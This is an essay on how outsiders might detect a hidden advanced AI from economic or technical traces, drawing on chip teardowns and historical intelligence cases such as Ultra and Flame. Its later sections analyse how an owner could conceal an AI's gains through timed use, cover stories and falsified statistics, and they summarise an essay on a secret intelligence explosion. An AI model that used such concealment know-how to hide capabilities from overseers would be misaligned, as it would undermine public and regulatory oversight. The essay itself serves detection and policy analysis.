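The weights λ and γ set how heavily the score penalises crowded wiring and crowded components. Shorter wires generally make a chip faster and reduce its power use. AlphaChip places the components many times and learns which placements score well. Google reported in 2024 that the tool had placed 25 blocks on its Trillium AI chip, with wires 6.2% shorter than in its engineers' layouts. On an earlier chip, the tool had placed ten blocks and shortened the wires by 3.2%.

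Other researchers dispute how good AlphaChip is. In 2023 Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and found that commercial software and an optimisation technique from the 1980s often did as well or better. The chip designer Igor Markov argued that the *Nature* paper left out information needed to reproduce it. Google's researchers replied that Kahng's team had not first trained the AI on earlier chips, which is central to the method, and had used far less computing power. *Nature* kept the paper and published an addendum.

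Google has used AlphaChip in several generations of its own chips, which is good evidence that the tool is useful. It is weaker evidence that AlphaChip beats the best alternatives, because Google compared it with its own engineers on designs that outsiders can't examine. Experts have argued about this comparison for five years, even though the method is published and the code is public.

More recent tools do other parts of chip design. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI that proposes and tests changes to code, had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future Google chip. In February 2026 Cadence, a major supplier of chip-design software, released an agent for writing and checking circuit code, and claimed that it made engineers up to ten times as productive. The start-up Verkor reported in 2026 that its agent had gone from a 219-word specification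 to a complete layout for a simple processor in 12 hours. The processor was about as fast as a low-end laptop chip from 2011, and Verkor tested it only in simulation.

OpenAI's experience may be the most relevant to detecting a hidden AI. Greg Brockman, its president, said in October 2025 that the company's models had substantially shrunk parts of the AI chip it was designing with Broadcom. He said human experts could have found the same improvements, and often already had them on their lists, but would have needed another month to get to them. If that is typical, an AI-designed chip will mostly look like one designed by a good team with more time.

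The improvements so far are also small compared with those from better manufacturing. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, said moving from its 7-nanometre process to its 5-nanometre one made a chip about 15% faster or cut its power use by about 30%. The process names no longer refer to any measurement, but a smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area.

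### What a teardown shows

Analysts can learn much about how a chip was made by taking it apart. They remove the packaging, strip or cut through the layers, and photograph them with electron microscopes. Analysts can then work out the manufacturing process, and often the factory, from the distances between transistors and wires. They can also identify the main processing units, measure their size and run speed tests on a working device. Yole Group's *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s SoC in HUAWEI Mate 60 Pro*, a commercial teardown report, also estimates the manufacturing cost and traces suppliers.

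A teardown can reveal something a company would rather hide. In 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart an AI processor from the Chinese technology company Huawei and found that TSMC had made part of it, although US sanctions barred TSMC from supplying Huawei.

Inspecting a chip can't reveal who or what designed its circuits. Layout software may leave irregular patterns that a person wouldn't draw, but every large chip company uses such software, and much of it includes AI. A patient human team, a public AI tool and a secret model could all produce the same layout.

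### The Mate 60 Pro

Huawei's Mate 60 Pro shows how outsiders can explain a surprising chip. The phone went on sale in August 2023, three years after US sanctions cut Huawei off from TSMC's advanced factories. Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023) reported that Huawei's specifications gave no information about how powerful the processor was.

The Mate 60 Pro's processor, the Kirin 9000s, measured 107 square millimetres, 2% more than an earlier Kirin that TSMC had made on its 5-nanometre process. Various features on the chip indicated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had made it. Its transistors and wires were spaced more tightly than in SMIC's 14-nanometre chips but less tightly than in 5-nanometre ones, so TechInsights concluded within days that SMIC had used a 7-nanometre process. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro*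 identified the process as the second generation of SMIC's 7-nanometre technology.

SMIC surprised observers by making the 7-nanometre chip in Huawei's 2023 phone without extreme ultraviolet lithography, a technique for printing very fine circuits that uses machines China cannot buy. SMIC used older machines and printed the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and more expensive and usually spoils more chips. TSMC had made its first 7-nanometre chips without extreme ultraviolet lithography in 2018, so engineers already knew it was possible. TechInsights had also found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in 2022. An analyst who knew these facts should have been only mildly surprised by the phone's chip, and would have had no reason to suspect a secret AI.

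The chip wasn't especially advanced by international standards either. In *Huawei Mate 60 Pro processor made on SMIC 7nm N+2 process*, Manners (2024) reports that the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said it was years behind American chips. She had a political interest in saying so, because she was defending her department's export controls, but the measurements support her. Progress since then has also been gradual. Wccftech's *Huawei's Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* describes a later Huawei processor that SMIC made on an improved process, still with the older type of machine.

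Known causes were enough to explain the chip, so the teardown provided no evidence that an AI had helped SMIC. An AI could still have helped to adjust SMIC's machines or reduce waste, because the teardown would have looked the same either way.

### Which industry would reveal more

Chips would reveal a hidden AI's work sooner than drugs would. If an AI started designing both in January 2027, the chip could be on sale in October 2028, after six months of design, six of mask-making and manufacture, and nine of testing and corrections. The first drug would enter phase 1 early in 2029, finish phase 2 around the start of 2035 and reach the market in 2039, if the regulator approved it.

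Drugs are easier to follow during development than chips, because trial registrations and licensing deals appear years before approval. Outsiders see little of a chip until it goes on sale, when they can measure almost all of its physical properties. A company that designs a chip for its own data centres, as Google does, may never sell one for analysts to take apart.

Analysts can also rule out ordinary causes more easily for chips. Once they know the manufacturing process, they can check whether a chip does more work per transistor or per watt than others made the same way. They have no similar way to measure how much a returning scientist or a faster regulator contributed to a drug. A chip that matched rivals made with a much better process would therefore be stronger evidence of unusual design ability than a successful drug.

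Unusual design ability isn't proof of AI. In 2020 Apple's M1 laptop processor matched or beat many Intel chips while using much less power. Part of its advantage came from TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which an analyst could account for. Much of the rest came from engineers Apple had been recruiting since it bought a small chip company in 2008.

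## Secret programmes that were inferred from indirect traces

A teardown can't show whether an AI designed a chip, but in other fields, since the 1940s, outsiders have used journals, serial numbers, share prices and computer code to work out things that governments and companies were hiding. People retell the successes more often than the failures, so these cases are better evidence of what makes such inferences work than of how often they work.

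### A silence in the physics journals

In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh. Two years earlier he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own, and he wanted to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no responses. American and British physicists, including those who had led the field, had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. In April he wrote to Stalin that the silence was a sign of secret work on a bomb, and urged him to start a Soviet project.

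Flyorov was right. American physicists had begun to withhold papers on fission in 1940, and by the time of his letter their government had decided to try to build a bomb. He made his inference about two years after the physicists began withholding papers.

Scientists had published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939, the year after its discovery. They were unlikely to lose interest in the subject so quickly, so the missing papers needed an explanation. Secret bomb research was one, but the wartime move of many physicists to radar could also explain the gap, and Flyorov couldn't rule that out using only a library. Stalin had better evidence, because Soviet spies had been reporting on British bomb research since the autumn of 1941. Historians disagree about how much Flyorov's letter influenced Stalin's decision to approve a small project in September 1942.

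A similar silence would be weaker evidence in AI, because companies already keep much of their work private. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method, citing competition and safety. If such a company published even less, an analyst could easily attribute the change to commercial motives. It would be more surprising if a group of university chemists who had published steadily for years suddenly stopped.

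### Counting tanks from their serial numbers

The missing papers suggested that a project existed, but not how big it was. Allied analysts in the same war wanted to know how many tanks Germany was making, and they estimated this from the serial numbers on captured ones. *The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories* (2024) gives the modern formula, which assumes that the numbers start at 1 and that every tank is equally likely to turn up:

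estimated total = M × (1 + 1/k) − 1

Here k is the number of tanks seen and M is the highest serial number among them. Suppose the Allies capture five tanks, numbered 23, 58, 71, 104 and 130. The estimate is 130 × 1.2 − 1, or 155. Of the numbers up to 130, 125 are missing, which makes an average gap of 25 for each tank seen, and the gap above the highest number is probably about the same size. With five tanks, an estimate like this is typically wrong by about 26.

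*An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes how American analysts in London began with markings from about 2,000 tyres in early 1943 and then moved on to tanks. The German authorities gave each tank manufacturer separate bands of serial numbers and often left the end of a band unused. The analysts noticed that low numbers within each block of 100 turned up more often than high ones, and used this difference to estimate how many numbers the factories had skipped.

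After the war, they could compare their results with the records of the German armaments ministry. The table shows tanks produced per month.

| Date | Serial-number estimate | Other Allied intelligence | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

The other estimates were so poor partly because spies and prisoners gave contradictory reports. Ruggles and Brodie recalled that an analyst could find a report to support any level of output, and so chose whichever level seemed reasonable. Estimates from serial numbers depended less on analysts' preconceptions. German factories needed the numbers to trace faults and supply spare parts, so they kept using them even after 1940, when they replaced manufacturers' names with codes for security.

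Before the Normandy landings, the analysts estimated Germany's production of Panther tanks from only two of them, each with 48 rubber-tyred wheels. They used the mould numbers on the tyres to estimate how many moulds existed, then asked British manufacturers how many tyres a mould could make. They concluded that Germany was building 270 Panthers a month. The true figure for February 1944 was 276.

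Estimates based on serial numbers were sometimes badly wrong. Analysts used the serial numbers of components to estimate that Germany had built 18,000 V-1 flying bombs in June and July 1944, but it had probably built no more than 6,000 because a shortage of sheet metal held up final assembly. They also underestimated the output of assault guns in 1942 by 71%, mainly because the people collecting markings in the field had neglected those vehicles.

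An analyst who estimated a hidden AI's output from its chips could overestimate it, as happened with the V-1, because a shortage of laboratories or willing users could slow the work just as a shortage of sheet metal slowed V-1 production. The analyst also couldn't count the output directly, since catalysts and chip designs don't carry serial numbers.

### Lithium and the share price

In the early 1950s Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, wanted to know which material fuelled the new hydrogen bomb. His colleague Herman Kahn refused to tell him. Alchian used a government yearbook to find the companies that produced the likely metals, and got their share prices from a broker. Shares in Lithium Corporation of America had risen far more than the others. He circulated a memo naming lithium, but RAND's head soon made him withdraw it, and no copy is known to survive.

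In *The stock market speaks*, Newhard (2014) repeated the study with share prices from the Wall Street Journal. He treated Castle Bravo, on 1 March 1954, as the relevant test because it was the first American test of a bomb fuelled by a solid lithium compound. The table gives the rise in each company's share price, calculated from his figures.

| Company | Metal | Two months before the test | All of 1954 |
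|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corporation | Lithium | +73% | +461% |
| Beryllium Corporation | Beryllium | +10% | +64% |
| American Smelting & Refining | Thallium | +2% | +61% |
| Metal Hydrides | Thorium | −12% | +62% |
| Dow Jones index | | +5% | +43% |

Lithium Corporation's shares did not react for several days after the test, while newspapers still described the device as atomic. They rose fastest after a report on 14 March that the device had been a hydrogen bomb. By 23 March they were 48% above their pre-test price.

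Alchian's answer was correct, but the evidence was weaker than the story suggests. He remembered the share price rising from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, before he wrote his memo. The recorded price was only $5.125 at the end of December and did not reach $13 until after the test. Manufacturers were also buying more lithium for grease and ceramics, which raised the company's profit for the first nine months of 1953 to $113,071, from $16,446 a year earlier. Newhard left out Foote Mineral, another lithium producer, whose share price might have helped to separate the effect of that demand from the effect of the bomb.

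Part of the secret was also public, because on 28 January 1954 the Wall Street Journal called lithium the key to a new top-secret hydrogen bomb that was simpler and cheaper than earlier models. Newhard thinks few people outside a small circle of scientists knew what Bravo would test, and he suggests that insiders traded on that knowledge. Insider trading is plausible, but investors who read the newspaper could have produced much of the rise.

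Alchian's question was also easy, because he was choosing among a few metals and knew that one of them was probably the answer. If he had searched the stock market for signs of an unknown military project, a 73% rise in two months would have been much weaker evidence. It also helped that Lithium Corporation was tiny and sold little besides lithium. Its reported earnings per share imply that the company was worth about $5 million before the test. DuPont made plutonium for the government, but it was too large and diversified for a weapons contract to show in its share price.

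### Whether markets would price a hidden AI

Some economists have looked for expected AI progress in interest rates. In an online post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (those left after subtracting inflation) would already be high. They developed the argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more. People who fear that AI will kill everyone have less reason to save too. A standard formula combines the two:

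real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ × expected growth in consumption

Impatience is how much people prefer to consume now rather than a year later, and γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If impatience is 1%, γ is 1, people expect 2% growth and nobody fears extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. If people expect 30% growth instead, the rate is 31%. Real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and colleagues wrote, so they concluded that either AI that could cause such growth or extinction was a long way off or markets were badly wrong.

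Whether expecting transformative AI would raise interest rates is disputed. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI takes over workers' income and the richest households control most of the AI. In this model, rates would rise substantially before the AI arrived. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can bring better products as well as more of them, and people may prefer to save a dollar if it will buy something much better in ten years.

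Even if the theory is right, it depends on investors' beliefs, and they can't react to an AI they don't know about. If they did know about the 500,000 hidden chips in the earlier table, they would expect at most about 0.9 points of extra growth for two years. With γ at 1, the formula raises the average real rate by 0.9 points over those two years but by only 0.06 points over 30 years, and 30-year bond yields often move that much in a day. A few insiders couldn't noticeably move a US government bond market worth about $30 trillion.

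A single company's shares are more promising. The secret catalyst in the earlier example would yield extra plastic worth about $200 million a year, nearly all of it profit because the plant uses no more raw material. That could double the earnings, and perhaps the share price, of a company that owned little else.

A share price can reveal a secret only if someone who knows it trades on it or tells someone who does. In 1954 American law hardly restrained such trading. A federal court did not rule against it until 1966, in a case about the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur. Scientists on a secret AI project who traded this way now would risk prosecution as well as exposure, and the catalyst might belong to a state company with no shares to buy. An analyst would also have to pick out the right company from the hundreds of listed ones whose shares double in an ordinary year.

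### Secret knowledge inside a cipher

Sometimes a product that anyone can inspect contains the secret. In 1977 the US government adopted a cipher called the Data Encryption Standard (DES) to protect commercial and official data. IBM had designed it a few years earlier with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, each of which uses eight tables called S-boxes. IBM published the tables but not its rules for choosing them, and many people suspected that the designers had hidden a weakness in the tables.

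Around 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a new attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a known way and follows the difference through the cipher. This gets round the main obstacle, which is that the attacker doesn't know the key, because the key cancels out:

(first message ⊕ key) ⊕ (second message ⊕ key) = first message ⊕ second message

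The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. An S-box turns some input differences into particular output differences more often than chance would, so an attacker with enough pairs can work out the key.

Biham and Shamir, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. Their attack was faster than trying every key for versions with up to 15 rounds, one fewer than the real cipher. They later extended it to all 16 rounds, but that version needed more than a million gigabytes of text that the attacker had persuaded the target to encrypt. DES would have been much weaker against the attack if its S-boxes had been chosen at random, which suggested that IBM had already known about the attack.

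Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, confirmed this shortly before Biham and Shamir's book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, went to press. He then published the design rules in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994). One rule allows at most 8 of the 32 possible input pairs with a given difference to produce the same output difference, so an attacker can predict the output difference of each active S-box no more than a quarter of the time. The team knew about the attack by 1974. After talks with the NSA, IBM kept the rules secret because they would have revealed the attack and reduced the United States' lead in cryptography.

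The evidence had been public for more than a decade, but most people who studied it had drawn the wrong conclusion. They were right that the tables held a secret, but they couldn't recognise it as a strength until somebody outside discovered the same technique. A hidden AI's chip layout or catalyst could puzzle experts in the same way, and they might explain it correctly only after they had caught up.

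### What one malicious file revealed

The Flame malware also used an unpublished method, and outsiders recognised it much faster. Security researchers discovered Flame in May 2012, mostly on computers in the Middle East. It had been used for spying since at least 2010, and it spread partly as a fake Windows update with a valid Microsoft signature.

The forgery exploited MD5, a method for reducing any file to a short fingerprint. Microsoft's system signed the fingerprint, so two files with the same fingerprint could share one signature. Flame's makers prepared a harmless-looking certificate and a malicious one with matching fingerprints, had Microsoft's system sign the first and copied the signature to the second. Academics had already published this kind of attack, called a chosen-prefix collision.

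Only the malicious certificate was available, but the Dutch cryptographer Marc Stevens had developed a technique that could reconstruct the colliding part of the missing one. Within days he saw that the pattern of differences between the two matched no published attack. He could be confident because researchers had described the known methods in detail and each leaves a recognisable pattern.

An unknown method can easily seem advanced. According to Network Computing, Stevens said at the time that designing the Flame attack had required "world-class cryptanalysis". Fillinger and Stevens, in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, later reconstructed most of the attack and found no sign of superior techniques. They estimated that each attempt took about 40,000 hours on one processor core, or three days on 560 cores, roughly 27 times as much computing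 as the best published method needed. An anonymous reviewer of their paper pointed out that the makers would not have needed a new method if they could have run a far cruder search, which also put a rough upper limit on their computing power.

Network Computing also quoted the cryptographer Matt Blaze, who thought the unpublished method strengthened the case that a state had made Flame. But he would have expected intelligence agencies to be very reluctant to risk exposing a new technique in malware. Wartime governments took similar care to protect their codebreaking. An equally careful owner of a hidden AI would avoid using its most revealing work in anything outsiders can obtain.

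### The yellow rain accusation

In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, accused Soviet-backed forces of using toxins against Hmong villagers in Laos and Khmer Rouge soldiers in Cambodia. Refugees had described poison falling from aircraft like yellow rain and handed over leaves with yellow spots. An American university laboratory reported traces of fungal toxins called trichothecenes in the spots and in the blood and urine of people who said they had been attacked.

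*The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) describes how scientists gradually worked out that yellow spots the US government had blamed on a poison weapon were bee droppings. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, was one of the main critics of the accusation, so he isn't a neutral source, but he and Julian Robinson rely heavily on the government's own declassified telegrams. In January 1982 a British defence scientist examined a sample under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. American officials then suggested that the weapon's makers had added pollen so that the poison would stay in victims' lungs, and an army intelligence analyst called it a "very clever, clever mixture".

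Under that explanation, a single batch of the weapon should contain the same pollen throughout. In 1983 Joan Nowicke, a pollen expert at the Smithsonian Institution, found that no two spots had the same mixture of pollen, even on one leaf, and that the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia. The next year Meselson and two bee experts watched wild honeybees in Thailand cover an acre with hundreds of thousands of yellow spots. In 1977, four years before Haig's speech, Chinese scientists had published the conclusion that bees caused a yellow rain in Jiangsu province.

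The laboratory evidence also proved unreliable. The university laboratory had worked with large amounts of the same toxins, so contamination was a serious risk. An internal government report later found that the laboratory had detected toxins in 24 of 146 people tested only for comparison. The US Army's laboratory found no toxins in the 251 environmental samples it tested. Investigators never recovered a chemical shell or rocket, although refugees had described about 400 attacks.

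The early interviews were also unreliable, because interviewers had talked only to people who said they had seen attacks and had asked leading questions. When a later American team interviewed witnesses again and questioned their neighbours, several accounts turned out to be hearsay. The US government never withdrew the charge, and *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) notes that it was still repeating the charge that year. Some researchers continued to think that chemical or biological attacks had happened, and *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* (Katz and Singer, 2007) concluded that the evidence strongly, though not definitively, supported this. Even if attacks did happen, the yellow spots were not evidence of them.

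The Soviet Union had a huge secret biological weapons programme, in breach of a 1972 treaty, but Meselson and Robinson found no evidence that it included these toxins. Someone who took yellow rain as proof that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty would have reached a true conclusion from bad evidence, because yellow rain was bee droppings. An analyst could likewise be right that a country has a hidden AI but cite as evidence an economic boom that the AI did not cause.

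### What a hidden AI would have to leave behind

The successful analysts had specific ideas that the evidence could contradict. The Allies could check the tank estimates against German records, and Stevens would have found a published pattern in Flame's file if its makers had used a published attack. The officials who defended the yellow rain charge changed their account of the weapon to fit the pollen. An analyst who suspects a hidden AI can avoid this by deciding beforehand what would count against the idea. It is better to predict that a company's next three chips will each do much more work per watt than rival chips made with the same process, which anyone could disprove by buying and testing the chips, than to predict that a country's productivity will be unusually high, which could have many other causes.

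Flyorov and Alchian could not examine a bomb, but few ordinary causes could explain what they saw. They still had to allow for some, such as physicists moving to radar work or demand for lithium grease. A national growth figure has dozens of possible ordinary causes, and an analyst can't examine how it was produced, as Stevens did with the Flame file. The closest equivalent to that file would be a molecule, proof or chip that experts could compare with every known way of making one.

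Even then, the analyst would have to work out whether a person or a machine had thought of the idea, which none of these earlier investigators had to do. They had to find out whether a project existed, what it used or how much it produced. When Stevens found an unknown method in Flame, he could assume that people had invented it.

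## How a state or company could hide the gains

The makers of the Flame malware used a secret technique for spying, although a more cautious owner might have saved it for something more important. The owner of a hidden AI would face the same choice. An AI that is never used leaves no economic trace, but it doesn't benefit its owner either. Each use brings some benefit but gives outsiders another chance to work out its source.

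### When to use a secret

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), the political scientist Robert Axelrod studied when a government should risk a resource such as a double agent, a broken code or a new weapon, and when it should save it for a more important event. He called the importance of the current event the stakes, and assumed that they do not depend on whether the government uses the resource.

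Axelrod illustrates the choice with a die. His figures fit a game in which the number rolled represents the stakes. A player who uses the resource wins twice that number in dollars and the game ends. A player who waits pays that number in dollars and rolls again. Always acting on the first roll wins $7 on average. Holding out for a three or higher wins $9 on average, minus about $0.75 paid while waiting, which leaves $8.25, the best possible result. Holding out for a six loses $3 on average, because the player pays an average of $15 while waiting for a $12 prize. Axelrod proved that the best policy in this kind of problem is to wait until the stakes reach a certain threshold and then act.

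Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to secret ways of breaking into a rival's computers, which stop working once the rival finds and fixes the flaw. They added two probabilities. Stealth (S) is the chance that the resource will still work next year if its owner uses it now. Persistence (P) is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner doesn't. If p is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, G is the average gain when they do, and w is the value today of a dollar next year, the resource is worth

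V = p × (G + w × S × V) + (1 − p) × w × P × V

The first part covers years when the owner acts, gains G and may still have the resource afterwards. The second covers years when the owner waits. Solving for V gives

V = p × G ÷ [(1 − w × P) + p × w × (P − S)]

Suppose a die roll sets the stakes each year, w is 0.9, persistence is 0.8 and stealth is 0.4. If the owner acts on a three or higher, p = 4/6 and G = 4.5, so the resource is worth 3 ÷ 0.52, or 5.77. The table compares the thresholds. Its last column instead uses payoffs of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which Axelrod and Iliev suggest better represent international affairs, where the biggest events matter far more than typical ones.

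| Lowest roll on which the owner acts | Value with payoffs of 1 to 6 | Value with payoffs of 1 to 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.47 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 5.75 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 5.77 | 19.2 |
| 4 | 5.43 | 20.3 |
| 5 | 4.58 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 2.94 | 15.7 |

The owner should therefore be more patient when rare events carry very high stakes. High persistence also favours waiting, because the resource will probably still be usable later, but high stealth favours early use, because the owner can probably use the resource again.

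Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to four cases, one of them economic. In 2010 China controlled 97% of world exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars. After Japan detained a Chinese fishing captain, China stopped the exports, and Japan released him within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in producing rare earths elsewhere, so China could not use the same threat again. Axelrod and Iliev think China would have done better to wait for higher stakes, since its control of the market would probably have lasted for years.

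The results concern cyber conflict, and four cases explained in hindsight are a weak test of any model. Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that the stakes are too vaguely defined to measure and that the model leaves out the losses an owner may suffer after discovery. Those losses matter a great deal for a hidden AI, because a state caught breaking a treaty could face sanctions or worse. If exposure takes 5 points from the owner in the game with payoffs of 1 to 6, the best threshold rises from three to four, and the resource is worth only 2.17.

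Persistence would differ greatly between companies and states. A company whose private AI model is two months ahead of public ones will almost certainly have lost that lead within a year, so its best choice under the threshold model is to use it at once. A state that cheats on a treaty holding everyone else back could keep its lead for much longer. If persistence is 1 and stealth is 0.5, the best threshold is four with ordinary payoffs and five with doubling ones. A treaty that most countries obey would therefore encourage a cheater to wait, which would leave fewer economic traces.

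In a 1979 footnote, Axelrod suggests that negotiators can sometimes divide a treaty into stages with similar stakes, so that no single moment is worth a surprise violation. But a long-lasting lead doesn't guarantee restraint. In another footnote, he notes that in a long peace, when important events are rare, a government may prefer to use its resource for surprise on smaller things, such as influencing what its rival spends on defence.

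### How the Allies protected their codebreaking

For years during the Second World War, the British made heavy use of secret intelligence, which they called Ultra, without the enemy recognising it. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park produced it by reading messages that Germany had encrypted on its Enigma machines, along with other German and Italian ciphers. Hinsley (1993), a historian who had worked at Bletchley, uses his lecture *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* to explain how commanders concealed this advantage.

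In the Mediterranean, decrypted messages told the British which supply ships would sail to German and Italian forces in North Africa. Before attacking a ship, commanders had to send an aircraft or submarine to sight it as if by chance, and the crew then radioed a report for the enemy to overhear. At times the British sank 40% to 60% of the ships. Germany and Italy concluded that Britain had 400 submarines in the area and a large reconnaissance force on Malta. Britain actually had 25 submarines in the area and three reconnaissance aircraft on Malta.

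Hiding Ultra was harder in the Atlantic, because the British mostly used it to steer convoys away from German submarines, and they couldn't stage a sighting of a ship that wasn't there. Germany had in effect detected an anomaly, since it had more and more U-boats at sea but they were finding fewer convoys. Britain instructed its pilots to tell German interrogators about a miraculous radar that could find submerged U-boats from hundreds of miles away, and it let captured U-boat men write home. When the German navy held an inquiry, its cipher experts ruled out a break in Enigma and the others blamed radar. The story was plausible because Britain did have radar and was improving it.

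Unlike most keepers of a secret, the British could read their rival's private discussions about it, so they could also check whether their cover stories were working. Deutsch notes in *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II* that they could dispel German suspicions with responses suited to each one.

To keep Ultra secret, Britain used time and aircraft to stage sightings and withheld some intelligence from the Soviet Union. It sent the Soviets summaries of German plans and attributed them to German officers who were leaking through Switzerland. Churchill wanted to send more, but the officials responsible for Ultra resisted because Germany was reading some Soviet ciphers. Officials in London attributed some of the intelligence to an invented agent called Boniface, whom Churchill kept mentioning until the end of the war, according to the London Review of Books' *Ultra and Mediterranean Strategy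 1941-1945*.

A well-known story claims that Churchill let Coventry burn to protect his intelligence. German bombers killed 507 civilians there on 14 November 1940. McIver (2002), in *Myth*, traces the story to books by F. W. Winterbotham, Anthony Cave Brown and William Stevenson. Martin Gilbert (2008), Churchill's biographer, found a different account in the government's papers. The decrypts showed that a big raid was coming but not where, and the air intelligence report listed five possible targets, all in or near London or on the Kent and Essex coasts. Churchill cancelled a weekend in the country and waited on a roof in London for the bombers.

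The one warning about Coventry came from a captured German pilot, who said that it and Birmingham would be attacked. Analysts doubted him because later information pointed to London. Once German radio beams revealed the target, the Air Ministry sent fighters to Coventry, bombed German airfields and called in fire engines from the surrounding area. The records suggest that analysts misjudged conflicting reports, and they contain no decision to sacrifice the city. The story that Britain sacrificed Coventry is therefore not good evidence of how much a government will give up to protect a secret.

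Britain kept Ultra from the public for almost 30 years after the war, although Bletchley employed about 7,000 people by early 1944. One reason for the long silence, according to Strange History (2015), was that several governments were still using Enigma. But even during the war, the secret spread beyond Britain and the United States. In 1943 a Soviet agent at Bletchley was passing decrypts to Moscow without the British knowing.

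### What hiding an AI's gains would cost

The owner of a hidden AI could slow down its gains so that no year looked unusual. On the generous earlier estimate, 500,000 hidden chips add $375 billion a year to output. If the owner phases them in steadily over two years, they add about $3.4 trillion in ten years. If the owner phases them in over all ten, they add about $1.9 trillion, or 44% less. The slower schedule would give very little extra protection from growth statistics, since even an analyst who knew which two years to check would detect the faster one only 16% of the time.

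Slowing down would be more useful where the data are detailed. In the earlier example, the secret catalyst raised exports in one trade category by 40%. The owner could spread that increase over five years, at about 7% a year, which would look much more like ordinary competition. But the owner would lose sales in the meantime, and rivals might find the same catalyst. Chemists could still test the plastic, and its quality would be just as surprising.

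Crediting human scientists seems cheaper, because the owner could sell the product immediately. But the scientists would have to answer questions from colleagues, patent examiners or customers about work they hadn't done, and any of the scientists could reveal the secret. A small team that solved hard problems in unrelated fields would also attract attention. An owner could reduce this risk by crediting a permitted AI instead, as the British credited a radar that really existed. Outsiders with access to the permitted model could try to reproduce the result. Their failure would be suspicious but far from conclusive, since a model may succeed only after thousands of attempts or with expert help.

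A state or company can avoid having customers by keeping the results for military or internal use. Governments can do this with inventions by issuing secrecy orders. The owner then gives up sales, exports and wider productivity gains, which for a large project could amount to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Some traces would remain, because the project still needs chips, electricity and staff, and an armed force that uses the results in combat shows its opponents what it can do. In the Second World War, Germany had plenty of evidence that something was wrong in the Atlantic, even though it had no access to the British codebreaking at Bletchley Park.

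A state could also publish smoothed statistics, which is easier if outsiders already doubt its official figures. Its own planners would then need a second, accurate set, and more officials would learn that the published one was false. The government would also have to hide the extra output everywhere it appeared, including in tax receipts, freight records and company accounts. Foreign customs offices would still record the exports. A company that did the same would be falsifying its accounts, a crime in most countries. But an analyst who found a mismatch between records would learn little from it, because records often differ even when no one has falsified them.

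### Whether a company could keep an intelligence explosion secret

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay, discusses an intelligence explosion in which a company uses AI to speed up its own AI research so much that its systems soon surpass people in every important field. The essay describes a secret intelligence explosion as somewhat unlikely but plausible.

It gives several reasons why a company might want secrecy. The company would be using its best models for research, so it would have less reason to sell them. Publicity could push competitors to race harder, help foreign spies decide what to steal, or lead the government to slow the project down or take it over. A government that took over might also impose secrecy, as governments do with large military projects.

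Funding is an obstacle to secrecy because investors like to see products and customers. Extrapolating roughly from training costs, the essay estimates that an intelligence explosion would cost between $70 million and $2 trillion, and uses $10 billion to $100 billion as its main case. Private investors have funded projects of that size, including Australia's $54 billion Gorgon gas project. The company could also keep selling weaker models, or work with firms in fields such as finance where a little extra intelligence is worth a lot. This part of the argument has become stronger since 2025 because the leading developers' revenues have grown so quickly. A company with that much income from declared models can pay for a good deal of research without telling investors exactly what it has found.

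Staff are a bigger problem for secrecy, because hundreds of people might know. The essay argues that AI workers could replace many of them, leaving a small team of researchers to direct thousands of agents, and that a company can monitor AI workers far more closely than people. One of the essay's reviewers doubted that companies would reorganise so quickly or override their employees' wishes. The July 2026 appeal by more than 1,200 laboratory employees suggests that some staff would speak up, but it is less certain that anyone would believe them. According to the essay, people would dismiss a vague warning as more AI hype, and one commenter argued that a whistleblower would need proof such as the model's research logs or internal correspondence.

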